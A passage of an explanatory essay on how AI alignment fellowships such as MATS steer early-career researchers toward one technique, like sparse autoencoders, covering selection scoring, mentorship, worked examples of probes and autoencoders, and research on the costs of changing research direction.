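# Early-career alignment researchers whose publications depend on one technique

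## Fellowships, streams and techniques

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Some of this work is mathematical, but much of it is experimental. Researchers train or question a language model, examine its behaviour or the numbers inside it, and test whether a method can catch or prevent a fault. Many newcomers start through a fellowship, a program that pays them to do supervised research for some weeks or months. They work on the research agenda of an established researcher, their mentor, and often write a first paper using a method the mentor already uses. If that method later proves less useful than expected, much of the work they can show employers may lose value. The main recent case is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading the inside of a language model, which drew many newcomers from 2023 and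 lost much of its standing from 2025.

### Why fellowships and not doctorates

In most sciences, beginners learn research by taking a doctorate. Alignment has a shorter route, which appeals partly because many people in the field expect very capable AI within a few years, making a five-year training look long. Prominent researchers without doctorates add to the appeal. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* points out that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic hold no graduate degree (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model). One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, joked to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that skipping a five-year doctorate had helped him most.

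There is also a serious case for doctorates. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that newcomers undervalue them, and that they teach people to develop and judge research ideas, the skill a research lead needs most. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* likewise treats getting into a top-ten machine learning PhD program as a path to leading research. A doctoral student also has years in which to drop a method that isn't working, while a fellow has about three months.

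The two routes overlap more than the argument implies. Among applicants to the MATS cohort before summer 2026, 28% were at doctoral level and 36% at master's level, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. So a newcomer to alignment may already have a record in physics or computer science to fall back on, but someone three years out of a bachelor's degree usually does not.

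### MATS, from application to paper

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is a fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London. Applicants first choose among seven broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and then apply to streams within them. One or more mentors run each stream around a shared research agenda. MATS makes offers based on how mentors and applicants rank each other. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and around 120 received offers, according to an analysis of fellow selection at MATS (2026). In summer 2022, the first round with open applications, the program accepted a third of applicants, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

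According to MATS, that summer 2026 cohort was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It ran for the usual twelve weeks, and MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend. MATS added its first autumn cohort as part of a move to three fellowships a year. That cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, with a stipend of $5,000 a month. The winter 2027 cohort starts on 19 January and returns to twelve weeks, with a stipend of $6,400 a month. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, and gives fellows in technical streams up to $16,000 a month for computing.

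Each fellow works full-time on a research project and meets their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, whose job is to keep projects moving. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through the fellowship and present their results at a closing symposium, so they may have only five or six weeks to carry out the plan.

Many projects need more time than the main program allows. An extension of six to twelve months begins about two weeks after the program ends, with continued mentorship and, under the winter 2027 terms, $7,680 a month. More than 80% of applicants receive it. MATS says fellows in the stream run by Anthropic's researchers frequently receive funding and mentorship after the program to complete their project, and that this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. A fellow who follows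 that path may spend a year or more with the project and method chosen in the first weeks.

MATS counts 631 alumni and more than 215 publications. Even if every paper had three fellows as authors, that would be about one paper per fellow, so the typical publication record from the program is short, though the newest cohorts still have papers to come. Three quarters of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. For many of them, the fellowship paper was probably the first work of theirs that an employer in the field could read.

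### The other programs

Several other programs follow the same pattern, with different lengths and pay:

- Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which its researchers pitch project ideas to fellows. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. The stipend is $3,850 a week, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing.
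- OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and expects a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.
- Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, in Berkeley, runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and pays $8,400 a month.
- LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into teams of three or four who write one paper together over 13 weeks. The stipend was £11,000 for summer 2026, as Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, advertised, and rises to £15,000 for the round that starts in January 2027.
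- Pivotal brought about 25 fellows to London for nine weeks in summer 2026, with up to six months of extension for strong projects. Its previous cohort received £6,000 to £8,000 each, according to Harvard's *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* listing.
- ERA runs for ten weeks in Cambridge and pays £10,000 for its winter 2027 round. The summer 2026 round ran from 6 July to 11 September, by the dates in C2D3's *ERA* notice.
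- SPAR is part-time and remote, and offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026.

SPAR is an earlier step than the other programs. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* places part-time, unpaid online programs at a lower level, where the aim is a first strong research result. It estimates that SPAR accepted about 20% of applicants in autumn 2025, while MATS accepted about 5% for summer 2026. Some newcomers will therefore have learned a method, and perhaps produced a small result with it, before starting a paid fellowship.

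### Questions and techniques

A technique is a specific method for answering a research question, such as whether a model is deceiving us. A researcher might look for deception by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations, by breaking those activations into readable parts with a sparse autoencoder, or by reading the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Any of these techniques can fail while the question stays just as important. If sparse autoencoders fail, a researcher known for work on detecting deception can switch to another technique more easily than one known for sparse autoencoders.

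Streams differ in whether they put the problem or the technique first. One autumn 2026 stream at MATS studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and fellows commit to that subject before their exact project is settled. Arthur Conmy's stream tests interpretability techniques on safety problems and compares them with simpler alternatives. Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, now asks for "whatever is the right tool for the job", which can mean no interpretability at all. This is partly because he has changed his mind. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page, since mid-2024 he has grown more pessimistic about ambitious attempts to explain models from the inside and does less basic science. A senior researcher can change direction like this and keep their reputation, but it is much less clear whether a fellow with one paper can.

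To see what the techniques do, it helps to follow one piece of text into a model. A language model turns each word, or fragment of a word, into a long list of numbers and revises the list at every layer. The list at a given layer is an activation vector. In a real model it has thousands of entries. Suppose here that it has three, and that when the model reads a request for instructions in chemistry the vector is

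x = (1.3, 3.4, 2.3).

No single entry means anything readable. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few meaningful parts. It holds a dictionary of directions, called features, usually many more than the vector has entries, and for each input it switches on only a handful. Say the dictionary has eight features. For this input six stay at zero, and two are active:

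- "chemistry", direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), strength 2
- "asks for instructions", direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), strength 3

Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results gives (1.2, 3.4, 2.4), which is close to the original vector but not equal to it. Training penalises the gap between the original vector and the rebuilt one, and it also penalises having many active features (some versions cap the number instead). A common form of the SAE minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ, where x is the original vector, x̂ is the rebuilt vector, the fᵢ are the non-negative feature strengths, and λ sets how much sparseness matters.

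A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it, and the name can be wrong. SAEs are attractive because they might reveal something nobody thought to look for, such as a feature that is active when a model is lying. But the features may meet the autoencoder's training objective and still miss what a safety researcher needs.

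A **probe** is far plainer. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activation vectors to detect one property, and it needs labelled examples: here, a pile of requests that people have marked harmful or harmless. The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each entry of the vector a weight, adds up the weighted entries with a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability. With weights (0.5, 1.0, −0.5) and a constant of −0.9, the vector above gives

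0.65 + 3.4 − 1.15 − 0.9 = 2.0,

and the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻²) turns that into a probability of about 0.88 that the request is harmful. The probe offers no list of readable parts and detects only the property in its labels. It is also cheap, and it often does the job. Nanda, in conversation with 80,000 Hours, called probes "a really simple, really boring technique that actually work".

A third technique, the **steering vector**, changes the model instead of reading it. Researchers take a direction that seems to represent some trait, such as the average difference between activations on polite and on rude text. They add it to the activation vector while the model runs and check whether its answers become more polite.

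The three techniques can be combined. A researcher can train a probe on the eight feature strengths from the SAE instead of on the three raw numbers, or use an SAE feature as a steering vector. This allows a direct comparison. If SAE features capture what the model represents, a classifier that uses them should have some advantage over one that does not.

### What counts as a negative result

The baseline in such a comparison is the simpler method, here the probe on raw activations. The downstream task is the practical job on which researchers compare the two methods, such as spotting harmful requests. A negative result is a finding that a technique does not do what its users hoped, or does no better than the baseline.

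Suppose a fellow trains a classifier on SAE features, and across many datasets and thousands of test cases it sorts 90% of requests correctly, while the baseline sorts 91%. The experiment ran as planned, with enough data to detect an advantage of a few percentage points. This negative result is useful because other researchers can stop counting on that advantage. But it covers only one downstream task, and SAEs might still help with something else, such as suggesting hypotheses about a model that researchers then check by other means.

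If a bug scrambled the labels or the sparse autoencoder (SAE) never trained properly, the experiment failed, and its low score is almost no evidence about the technique. An experiment can also run correctly and be inconclusive. With only 50 test requests, 45 correct answers against 46 is a difference of one request, and the SAE could be much better or much worse than the method it was compared with.

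Failed experiments and negative results are harder to tell apart in a real project than on paper, because a defender of the technique can nearly always reply, sometimes correctly, that a larger or better-trained autoencoder would have beaten the baseline. To answer that objection, the fellow has to try several autoencoders, tune the baseline just as carefully, and repeat the comparison across datasets. That can take longer than writing up one encouraging example, and the fellow has ten or twelve weeks, a mentor who may have built the technique, and perhaps no other paper in the field.

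Does dependence on one technique discourage researchers from reporting negative results about it? Can the people who train, fund and hire these researchers make it easier for them to switch to another?

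## How a stream ties a newcomer to a technique

### The selection score

A newcomer can start to depend on a technique before they have a mentor. In summer 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, whereas earlier each stream had mostly read its own. The analysis of fellow selection at MATS, which is unsigned and dates from May 2026, sets out how this worked. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written rubrics. On the empirical track the grades went into one score:

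score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Roughly the top 600 applicants could then apply to particular streams.

Before adding up the grades, MATS multiplied the research skills grade by a number for relevance. This was 1.0 if the applicant's experience was direct, meaning close to the work of the streams they were applying to, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant. For example, on a simpler scale of 0 to 100 (MATS's ran from 0 to 4), an applicant might have 80 for research skills and 70 for each of the other two grades.

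| Experience | Research skills after the multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80 | 40 + 24.5 + 10.5 = 75 |
| Adjacent | 68 | 34 + 24.5 + 10.5 = 69 |
| Distant | 48 | 24 + 24.5 + 10.5 = 59 |

With distant experience, the applicant loses 16 points and cannot make them up through better technical execution. Each extra point in technical execution adds only 0.35 to the score, so the applicant would need about 46 more, but a grade of 70 leaves room for only 30. Full marks in both technical execution and soft skills would bring the total to only 74.

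Applicants to a stream benefit from having already worked on its subject. The MATS website describes the strongest candidates as having credible references and a track record or skills relevant to their chosen stream. A physicist who hopes to join an interpretability stream would do well to finish a small interpretability project first, and will probably learn whichever technique is popular that year.

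MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, one of the 31 parts of the analysis, tests whether the multipliers match what mentors want. At the end of selection, each stream submits a ranked list of the applicants it would take. A good score should be higher for applicants on at least one list than for those on none. The test uses AUC, the chance that a random listed applicant outscores a random unlisted one. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. Among 480 applicants with complete grades, 65 of whom made a list, the actual score had an AUC of 0.674. MATS then tried other multipliers, from 0.7 to 1.0 for adjacent experience and from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant experience, and no combination beat the existing one by more than 0.01.

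The analysis's conclusion that the multipliers are "essentially optimal" is too strong. With only 65 successes, the 95% confidence interval on the score's AUC runs from about 0.60 to 0.74, so a difference of 0.01 means very little. MATS also never tried a multiplier above 0.7 for distant experience, so the test can't show whether the penalty should exist. And nearly everyone in the sample had already passed a screen that included the penalty, so the sample left out many of the people it hurt most.

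Mentors' lists also show only whom mentors want, not who goes on to do good research. MATS had no mentor ratings for the summer 2026 fellows when it ran the analysis. For three earlier cohorts, MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with the ratings that mentors gave later. Application features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, but those features did not include relevance to the stream. People with distant experience may still do just as well once they arrive.

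Interpretability streams seem to have put the most weight on relevant experience. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical streams and estimates how much each grade raised an applicant's odds of making a list in each group, holding the other grades fixed. Among the eight interpretability streams, a rise of one standard deviation in relevance-adjusted research skills multiplied the odds by about 2.2. The figure was about 1.3 for streams on AI control and oversight, which study how to supervise and contain models that might misbehave, and 1.1 for streams that test models for dangerous capabilities. The gap is large, although the grade doesn't separate skill from relevance and each group drew different applicants. Mathematics, one of the most transferable research skills, counted for still more in interpretability, multiplying the odds by about 3.2.

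### How much the score binds

The multiplier depends mainly on subject area. An applicant who has trained probes would presumably count as having direct experience for a stream whose mentor works on SAEs, since both are interpretability. The score therefore pushes newcomers to specialise in a subject early, but towards a single technique only where one technique dominates the subject, as SAEs nearly did in interpretability for a while.

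The score also only screens applicants. In the analysis for MATS, it predicted the mentors' lists well across all empirical applicants (AUC 0.82), but less well among those who passed the screen (0.68). Mentors made the final choice, and they used the score very differently. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* correlates each stream's order of preference with the order of the scores. The correlation was +0.88 in Roger Grosse's stream and −0.60 in Arthur Conmy's, so Conmy tended to prefer the lower scorers on the list. Each of them ranked only eight people, so chance could explain much of this.

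Applicants usually apply to several streams. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the 1,059 people who reached the last stage made 9,143 applications to streams, an average of between eight and nine each. Of 108 applicants who accepted an offer, only 40 joined the stream they had ranked first, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Another 26 joined their second or third choice, 24 joined a stream lower on their list, and 18 joined one that was not on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list. For a fair number of fellows, then, the technique in their first paper depends partly on luck in the matching, and an employer would be wrong to read it as a settled preference.

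MATS has since changed its application order, so empirical applicants for the winter 2027 cohort took one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill before choosing their streams.

A mentor's own training course can tie a newcomer to a technique more closely than any of this. Neel Nanda selects fellows through a separate process, and 14 people who had been through Nanda's training failed the central score in summer 2026. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, streams still ranked eight of them. They ranked none of the 892 other applicants who had failed it and had no special route forward. Nanda's own list may account for some or all of the eight. Either way, a few weeks of training with one mentor could matter more than the program's general assessment.

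In their retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe the course Nanda ran that year. For three weeks, 30 trainees heard lectures on the core techniques of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model. The lectures covered SAEs, and the reading groups covered *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that did much to popularize them. The trainees then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose ten of them for the main program, mostly based on their sprint work. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects there, so they had a technique and a project before they reached Berkeley.

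### Choosing a project

Most fellows get their project after admission, and their mentor strongly influences what it is. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed the winter 2023–24 cohort, they found that mentors most often shaped their fellows' research, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. This follows from how MATS built its cohorts at the time. It chose mentors first and then chose fellows to fit what the mentors wanted, because it believed that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects and because funders gave partly according to their enthusiasm for particular mentors.

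The techniques in a cohort therefore depended on which mentors MATS had picked. At the end of that winter program, 52% of the fellows' talks were on interpretability, and 37% were on mechanistic interpretability specifically. Rocket and colleagues thought this was too much and planned to reduce it. They also noted that a program with about 60 fellows, in a field of about 500 technical researchers, could steer the whole field by accident. Interpretability's share looked smaller by summer 2026, when it accounted for eight of the 34 empirical streams that MATS analysed. The comparison is rough because it sets streams against talks, and the count leaves out Nanda's stream and three whose mentors had withdrawn. But anyone who entered the field through the winter 2023–24 cohort was quite likely to start in interpretability, just as SAEs were becoming fashionable.

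Streams vary a lot in how much they fix in advance. In MATS's autumn 2026 descriptions, a stream that builds benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity assigns the direction but promises fellows "significant tactical freedom". One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to scope their own project and is willing to let them try several in the first week. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, pairs each fellow with a mentor, but most work on more than one project and some have more than one mentor.

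A fellow can complete several projects and still have little freedom to change technique. All the work at the Alignment Research Center belongs to one programme for explaining neural networks mathematically, so a fellow who has done three projects there may still have only one kind of expertise. A fellow in the cybersecurity stream is assigned a single direction but can try another way of building a benchmark if the first fails, while keeping the same research question. Fellows have the least freedom when the assignment specifies the method, for example when a mentor asks for a better way to train SAEs. If SAEs then disappoint, no part of the project can continue without them.

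### Streams with many mentors

The stream run by Anthropic's researchers works differently from one with a single mentor. MATS's page *Anthropic* lists eleven mentors who share one application. The program starts with a session where the researchers pitch projects, and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out before they submit their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has an assigned project. Whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor, and other researchers can join as co-mentors.

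A fellow in this stream sees a range of questions and methods before committing to any of them. The projects include deliberately training models to misbehave to study how misbehaviour arises, defending models against attacks, and looking at model internals. Only three of the eleven mentors list interpretability among their areas. One of them, Samuel Marks, wants to detect when models are lying, and is interested in both looking inside the model and finding better ways to question it from outside. The stream asks for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", which is a general skill. A small stream whose only mentor works on one technique has more reason to ask for experience with that technique.

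The first week gives limited protection. A fellow may find in that time that a dataset doesn't exist or that an idea is trivial, but a week is far too short to learn that a technique loses to a simple baseline across many datasets. After that, the fellow is in much the same position as anyone else, with one project and one primary mentor who makes the main decisions. The mentors also share an employer, so fellows choose among projects that Anthropic's researchers find promising.

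A shared stream probably helps a fellow more later on. Co-mentors attend project meetings, and fellows share code and infrastructure across projects, so several senior people may get to know a fellow's work. Some of them will have no stake in the project's technique if it fails. This is a guess based on how the stream is set up. MATS reports its publication and job figures by cohort, not by type of stream, so they can't be used to tell whether fellows from shared streams move to another technique more easily.

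The shared Anthropic and OpenAI stream in the summer 2026 cohort set its applicants a take-home test. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of just 0.05 between the central score and results on that test. The 87 people who took it had already passed several filters, which would weaken any correlation. The result is still weak evidence that a score that includes a relevance penalty does little to predict how well someone handles an unfamiliar task.

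### The first paper

Midway through the program, a fellow whose technique is going badly can press on or start again, and wanting to publish is a reason to press on. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, more than 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. That share had fallen since the start of the program, whereas in the summer 2023 cohort it had risen. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter fellows had concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly". They meant this as good news, and for most fellows it surely was, but concentrating on finishing a paper in ten weeks also keeps a fellow with the technique they were using in week three.

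MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks fellows' papers by cohort. Of 199 fellows who finished between the winter 2023–24 and winter 2024–25 rounds, 146 (73%) had published at least once by spring 2026, with a median of one to three papers depending on the group. Of the 87 fellows in the cohort just before summer 2026, only 12 had published, mostly because they had had about six months. If a fellow has two papers and both came from the fellowship project, the two probably use the same technique.

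Early papers also seem to lead to more papers. In the two most recent cohorts in that data, reviewers' scores of applicants' publication records were the best single predictor of whether a fellow published after the program. The samples are small, and MATS tested its models on the same people it had fitted them to, so the predictions look better than they should. The link may also partly reflect that some people are more productive than others, both before and after MATS. The unsigned analysis still recommends that reviewers keep scoring publication record, because it was the most consistent signal across cohorts. Nothing in the data suggests that the earlier papers need to use the stream's technique, so a paper in another field would presumably count.

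About 75% of fellows then continue the same work in the extension, which MATS (2026) estimates accounts for around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. To get in, a fellow needs their mentor's endorsement and a good result in a double-blind review of the work they submitted during the first twelve weeks. A fellow who dropped the mentor's technique halfway through might do worse on both, because the mentor may be less enthusiastic and the reviewers will see half a project. But MATS expects fellows to work with a lot of autonomy during the extension, and six to twelve months is enough time to learn a second technique if the mentor doesn't object.

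The skills fellows pick up are broader than their papers. In winter 2023–24, fellows rated themselves out of ten at the start and end of the program. On average, their technical depth in their chosen direction rose by 1.5 points, and their breadth, meaning their understanding of the major alignment organisations' agendas, rose by 1.9. For interpretability, the survey's example of depth was fluency with TransformerLens, a software library for looking inside language models, which is useful for probes and steering vectors as well as SAEs. These are self-ratings, and understanding another group's agenda takes much less skill than contributing to it. But a fellow who wants to move has at least a fair idea of where they could go.

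In a survey that MATS ran in 2024, two of 72 alumni suggested they might have built more general skills without the program. One said they would otherwise have spent more time learning to code, and the other thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Others said the program had improved their technical skills.

### The reference and the next job

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again, and 123 replied. Asked how the program had helped, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and drew mostly alumni who were doing well and had stayed in touch. It is fairly good evidence of what helps when things go well, but poor evidence about the people most at risk, because someone whose technique had failed and who had left the field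 would have been much less likely to reply.

Fellows keep almost all of their connections when they change technique. A stronger resume still helps them only to the extent that readers care more about their ability than about the topic of the paper. The survey didn't separate general skills from technique-specific ones, which makes it much harder to judge how exposed these alumni are.

References may matter more than their place in that list suggests. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the strongest signal in hiring was direct experience of working with the candidate, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had it, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Organisations have few people who can supervise juniors and can't risk a bad hire, so they rely on the judgement of someone they know.

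Applicants to the fellowship were also more likely to be ranked by a stream if they had a referee at an AI safety organisation. In summer 2026, streams ranked 19.6% of these applicants and 7.2% of the others, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. People with such referees differ in many other ways, since they have usually worked in the field already. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, among 59 fellows in the previous cohort, having such a referee did not help predict mentors' later ratings once reviewers' scores were known.

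A mentor's reference ties a fellow only loosely to the mentor's technique. Employers want to know whether the candidate has good judgement, works fast and needs little supervision, and a mentor can vouch for these qualities after the technique has failed. When MATS had mentors score fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, a single underlying factor accounted for 60–70% of the variation, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression of each fellow. A mentor who thinks highly of a fellow will probably recommend them warmly for work on something else. Nanda, for example, has moved away from much of the basic science that earlier fellows worked on, but he can still write them a good reference.

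The mentor's reference has limits. It counts most with colleagues who know the mentor, many of whom will work on similar things. If the fellow and mentor have fallen out over whether the technique works, the fellow may have no comparable reference to offer instead. Interviewees also told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. That doubt is strongest for a fellow who has only carried out a mentor's idea with a mentor's method.

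The first job can then extend the specialisation. The same interviews found strong demand for people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda, and someone who already knows the agenda's main technique has an advantage. Frontier AI companies would also consider outsiders with specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, for safety research roles. So a fellow may have better job prospects by staying with the same technique, at least at first. Most of the technical organisations expected this to change within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experiments and finding new research directions becomes more valuable. If they are right, being quick with one technique will soon be worth less, even if the technique still works.

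A fellowship project can last well beyond the fellowship. One respondent to the 2024 survey had returned to a doctorate and was trying to turn an idea from the program into a thesis project. Another had been working through research ideas with their mentor for almost two years. A third said that their MATS workshop paper and the skills they built in the program led directly to a job in alignment. All three seem to have been glad of it.

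### The case for tight streams

Beginners need close supervision, and mentors supervise best when they know the technique. A mentor who has trained dozens of SAEs can look at a strange result and guess that the learning rate was too high. With a method they have never used, the mentor may need a week to diagnose a similar problem, and the fellow has only ten or twelve weeks. A mentor can also hand over working code for a familiar technique, and knows which experiments other people have already tried with it.

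Mentors' time is also limited. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said that taking on one more fellow would slow their own projects. If all of a mentor's fellows use related methods, the mentor can explain something once to several of them, and they can help each other. Rocket and colleagues quote a fellow who credited a mentor's advice on research directions and said "I would have done waaaaay less valuable research on my own". Another fellow, who had one mentor who left the research direction open, felt mostly alone. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and the mentors who helped least were generally short of time or new to mentoring.

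It would be unfair to see tight streams mainly as a way for mentors to get cheap labor. Many more mentors expected the winter program to advance their own agenda than later said it had. Rocket and colleagues attribute this gap to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than could be done in ten weeks.

These are good arguments for giving every project one experienced supervisor who knows the method, but weaker ones for giving every fellow only one method to choose from. The Anthropic stream keeps a primary mentor for each project and still lets fellows explore their options first, but this takes eleven researchers, so a lone mentor with two fellows can't do the same. A lone mentor can still choose projects that require the fellow to build a serious baseline, so the fellow leaves with two techniques.

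Fellows and programs also face different risks. Rocket and colleagues say that MATS aims for a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that the program does some good even if several agendas fail. This is sensible for a program, and tight streams suit it because each mentor can pursue one idea in depth. But a fellow usually has time for only one of those bets, so they can't diversify.

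## What a researcher loses by changing technique

When a technique such as SAEs produces disappointing results, a researcher's papers on it become less valuable to employers, whether or not the researcher keeps using it. Switching to another technique adds a separate loss, mostly the weeks spent learning it and a paper the researcher would otherwise have written.

### General and specific skill

Suppose a researcher's record has two parts. The general part, G, covers coding, experimental judgment and writing, which are useful with any technique. The technique-specific part, S, covers knowledge, code and reputation that are useful with only one. If p is the chance that employers still value the technique, the record is worth

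G + pS.

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which does so mainly at the firm that provides it. These researchers' skill is specific to a technique instead of a firm. That is safer in one way, because several groups may use the technique and a researcher can move between them, but riskier in another, because they may all lose interest at about the same time if the technique fails.

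The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured G or S for a real researcher. The example uses two records, each with parts that add up to 100, and p falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

| Record | Worth at p = 0.9 | Worth at p = 0.3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 60, S = 40 | 60 + 36 = 96 | 60 + 12 = 72 | 24 |
| G = 85, S = 15 | 85 + 13.5 = 98.5 | 85 + 4.5 = 89.5 | 9 |

The loss is S times the fall in p. While the technique is popular, the two records look almost equally good, so neither researcher has much reason to notice the difference.

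Employers can't directly see whether a fellow picks sensible controls and writes reliable code. If the fellow has only one paper, they have to judge these skills from a sparse autoencoder experiment. A careful paper shows them even if the technique has failed, but only to someone who reads it properly. A recruiter with many applications may see "autoencoder" in the title and move on, so a mentor's reference can help.

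A single value of p also leaves out differences between employers. If three groups in ten still want people who know SAEs, a researcher can apply to those three and may lose less than the model suggests. But everyone else who trained on SAEs in the same couple of years can apply to them too, and that competition may reduce the advantage.

### The weeks it takes

Suppose a researcher needs four weeks to learn a new technique well enough to trust their own results with it. That is 40% of a ten-week fellowship, about 15% of a six-month extension, and under 8% of a year. A fellow who finds out halfway through the ten weeks that their first technique isn't working, and switches, would spend 80% of the remaining time learning the new one.

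The model can show when switching is worthwhile. If finishing the SAE paper would add 5 points to G and 10 to S, and p is 0.3, the finished paper is worth 5 + 3 = 8 points. A similar paper using probes, which have a 0.9 chance of being valued by employers, is worth 5 + 9 = 14. A fellow who is sure to finish the SAE paper therefore gains by switching only if the chance of finishing the probe paper is above 8/14, or about 57%. Most fellows with a year left would accept that risk, but few should if they have five weeks left and need four of them to learn the new technique.

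A fellow can therefore be right to finish a paper on a technique they no longer believe in, at least for the sake of their own record. The length of the funding can also matter as much as the size of S.

### The pivot penalty

The best data on what researchers lose when they change direction come from science as a whole. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far each paper departs from its author's earlier work and how well the paper does.

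They used references to measure the distance. For each new paper, they counted how many of its references go to each journal, which gives a list of numbers, a. They did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years, which gives a second list, b. The pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites no journal that the author cited in those three years. Hill and colleagues give the examples of three researchers who each wrote a paper on COVID-19 in 2020. The pivot was small for one (0.18), moderate for another (0.51) and almost complete for the third (0.95).

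A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited papers of its year and field. Across 25.8 million papers, the hit rate was 7.4% for the smallest pivots and 2.2% for the largest. The average is about 5% by definition, so researchers who stay close to their previous work do somewhat better than average, while those who move furthest from it have less than half the average hit rate.

Some of this gap could exist because weaker researchers move more often. To check, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher and still found a penalty, though a smaller one. The penalty was also slightly milder early in a career, when researchers have less expertise to leave behind.

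The result doesn't seem to depend much on how Hill and colleagues measured pivots. Their main analysis sorts references into 40,225 journals. When they used 154 broad fields instead, most pivots looked smaller, as expected, but larger ones still went with fewer hits. The same happened when they compared each paper with all of an author's earlier work instead of the last three years. A very large pivot might also come from a database error that merges two people with the same name, so they checked ten authors with pivots above 0.95 by hand. All ten pivots were real.

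Hill and colleagues found the penalty in patents as well. Inventors' pivots tend to be either very small or very large. They suggest this may be because companies often assign inventors to a direction, which makes inventors a little like fellows who work on whatever their mentor proposes.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, organised one evaluation of an earlier version of the paper (Kao and Reinstein, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025). In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the anonymous reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the method but questioned the use of journals rather than fields, a concern that the test with 154 fields largely resolves. The reviewer also thought that journals' preferences may have changed over time, that the paper had explored the benefits of pivoting too little, and that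 the timing of rewards might explain part of the pattern.

The point about timing matters most for someone deciding whether to move, because Hill and colleagues score each paper by its own citations. A researcher may learn enough from a poorly cited first paper in a new area to write a good third one. In that case, the penalty reflects an initial loss that the researcher might make up by staying in the area.

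The evidence closest to a fellow's career stage comes from doctoral admissions. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) compares applicants to one large American research university who applied in their previous discipline with those who applied in another. Programs admitted the pivoters less often. Among those who enrolled, an average-sized pivot was associated with a 10.7% lower graduation hazard (the chance that a student who is still enrolled graduates in a given period). There is no reliable evidence that pivoters compensated with unusually influential papers, either on average or at the top end.

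The pivoters also already had slightly weaker academic records, and some may have changed discipline because their previous university didn't offer the one they wanted. A less selective university might also treat them better. Moving from, say, chemistry to economics is a far bigger change than a fellow makes by dropping SAEs, and is closer to a chemist's move into alignment.

### When a paper that others relied on fails

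People who choose to pivot may differ from those who don't in ways that no dataset records, such as being bored or out of ideas. Hill and colleagues therefore studied researchers who had an outside reason to move because a paper they were building on had been retracted. These researchers had less to build on, though they had done nothing wrong. A fellow whose technique fails is in a similar position.

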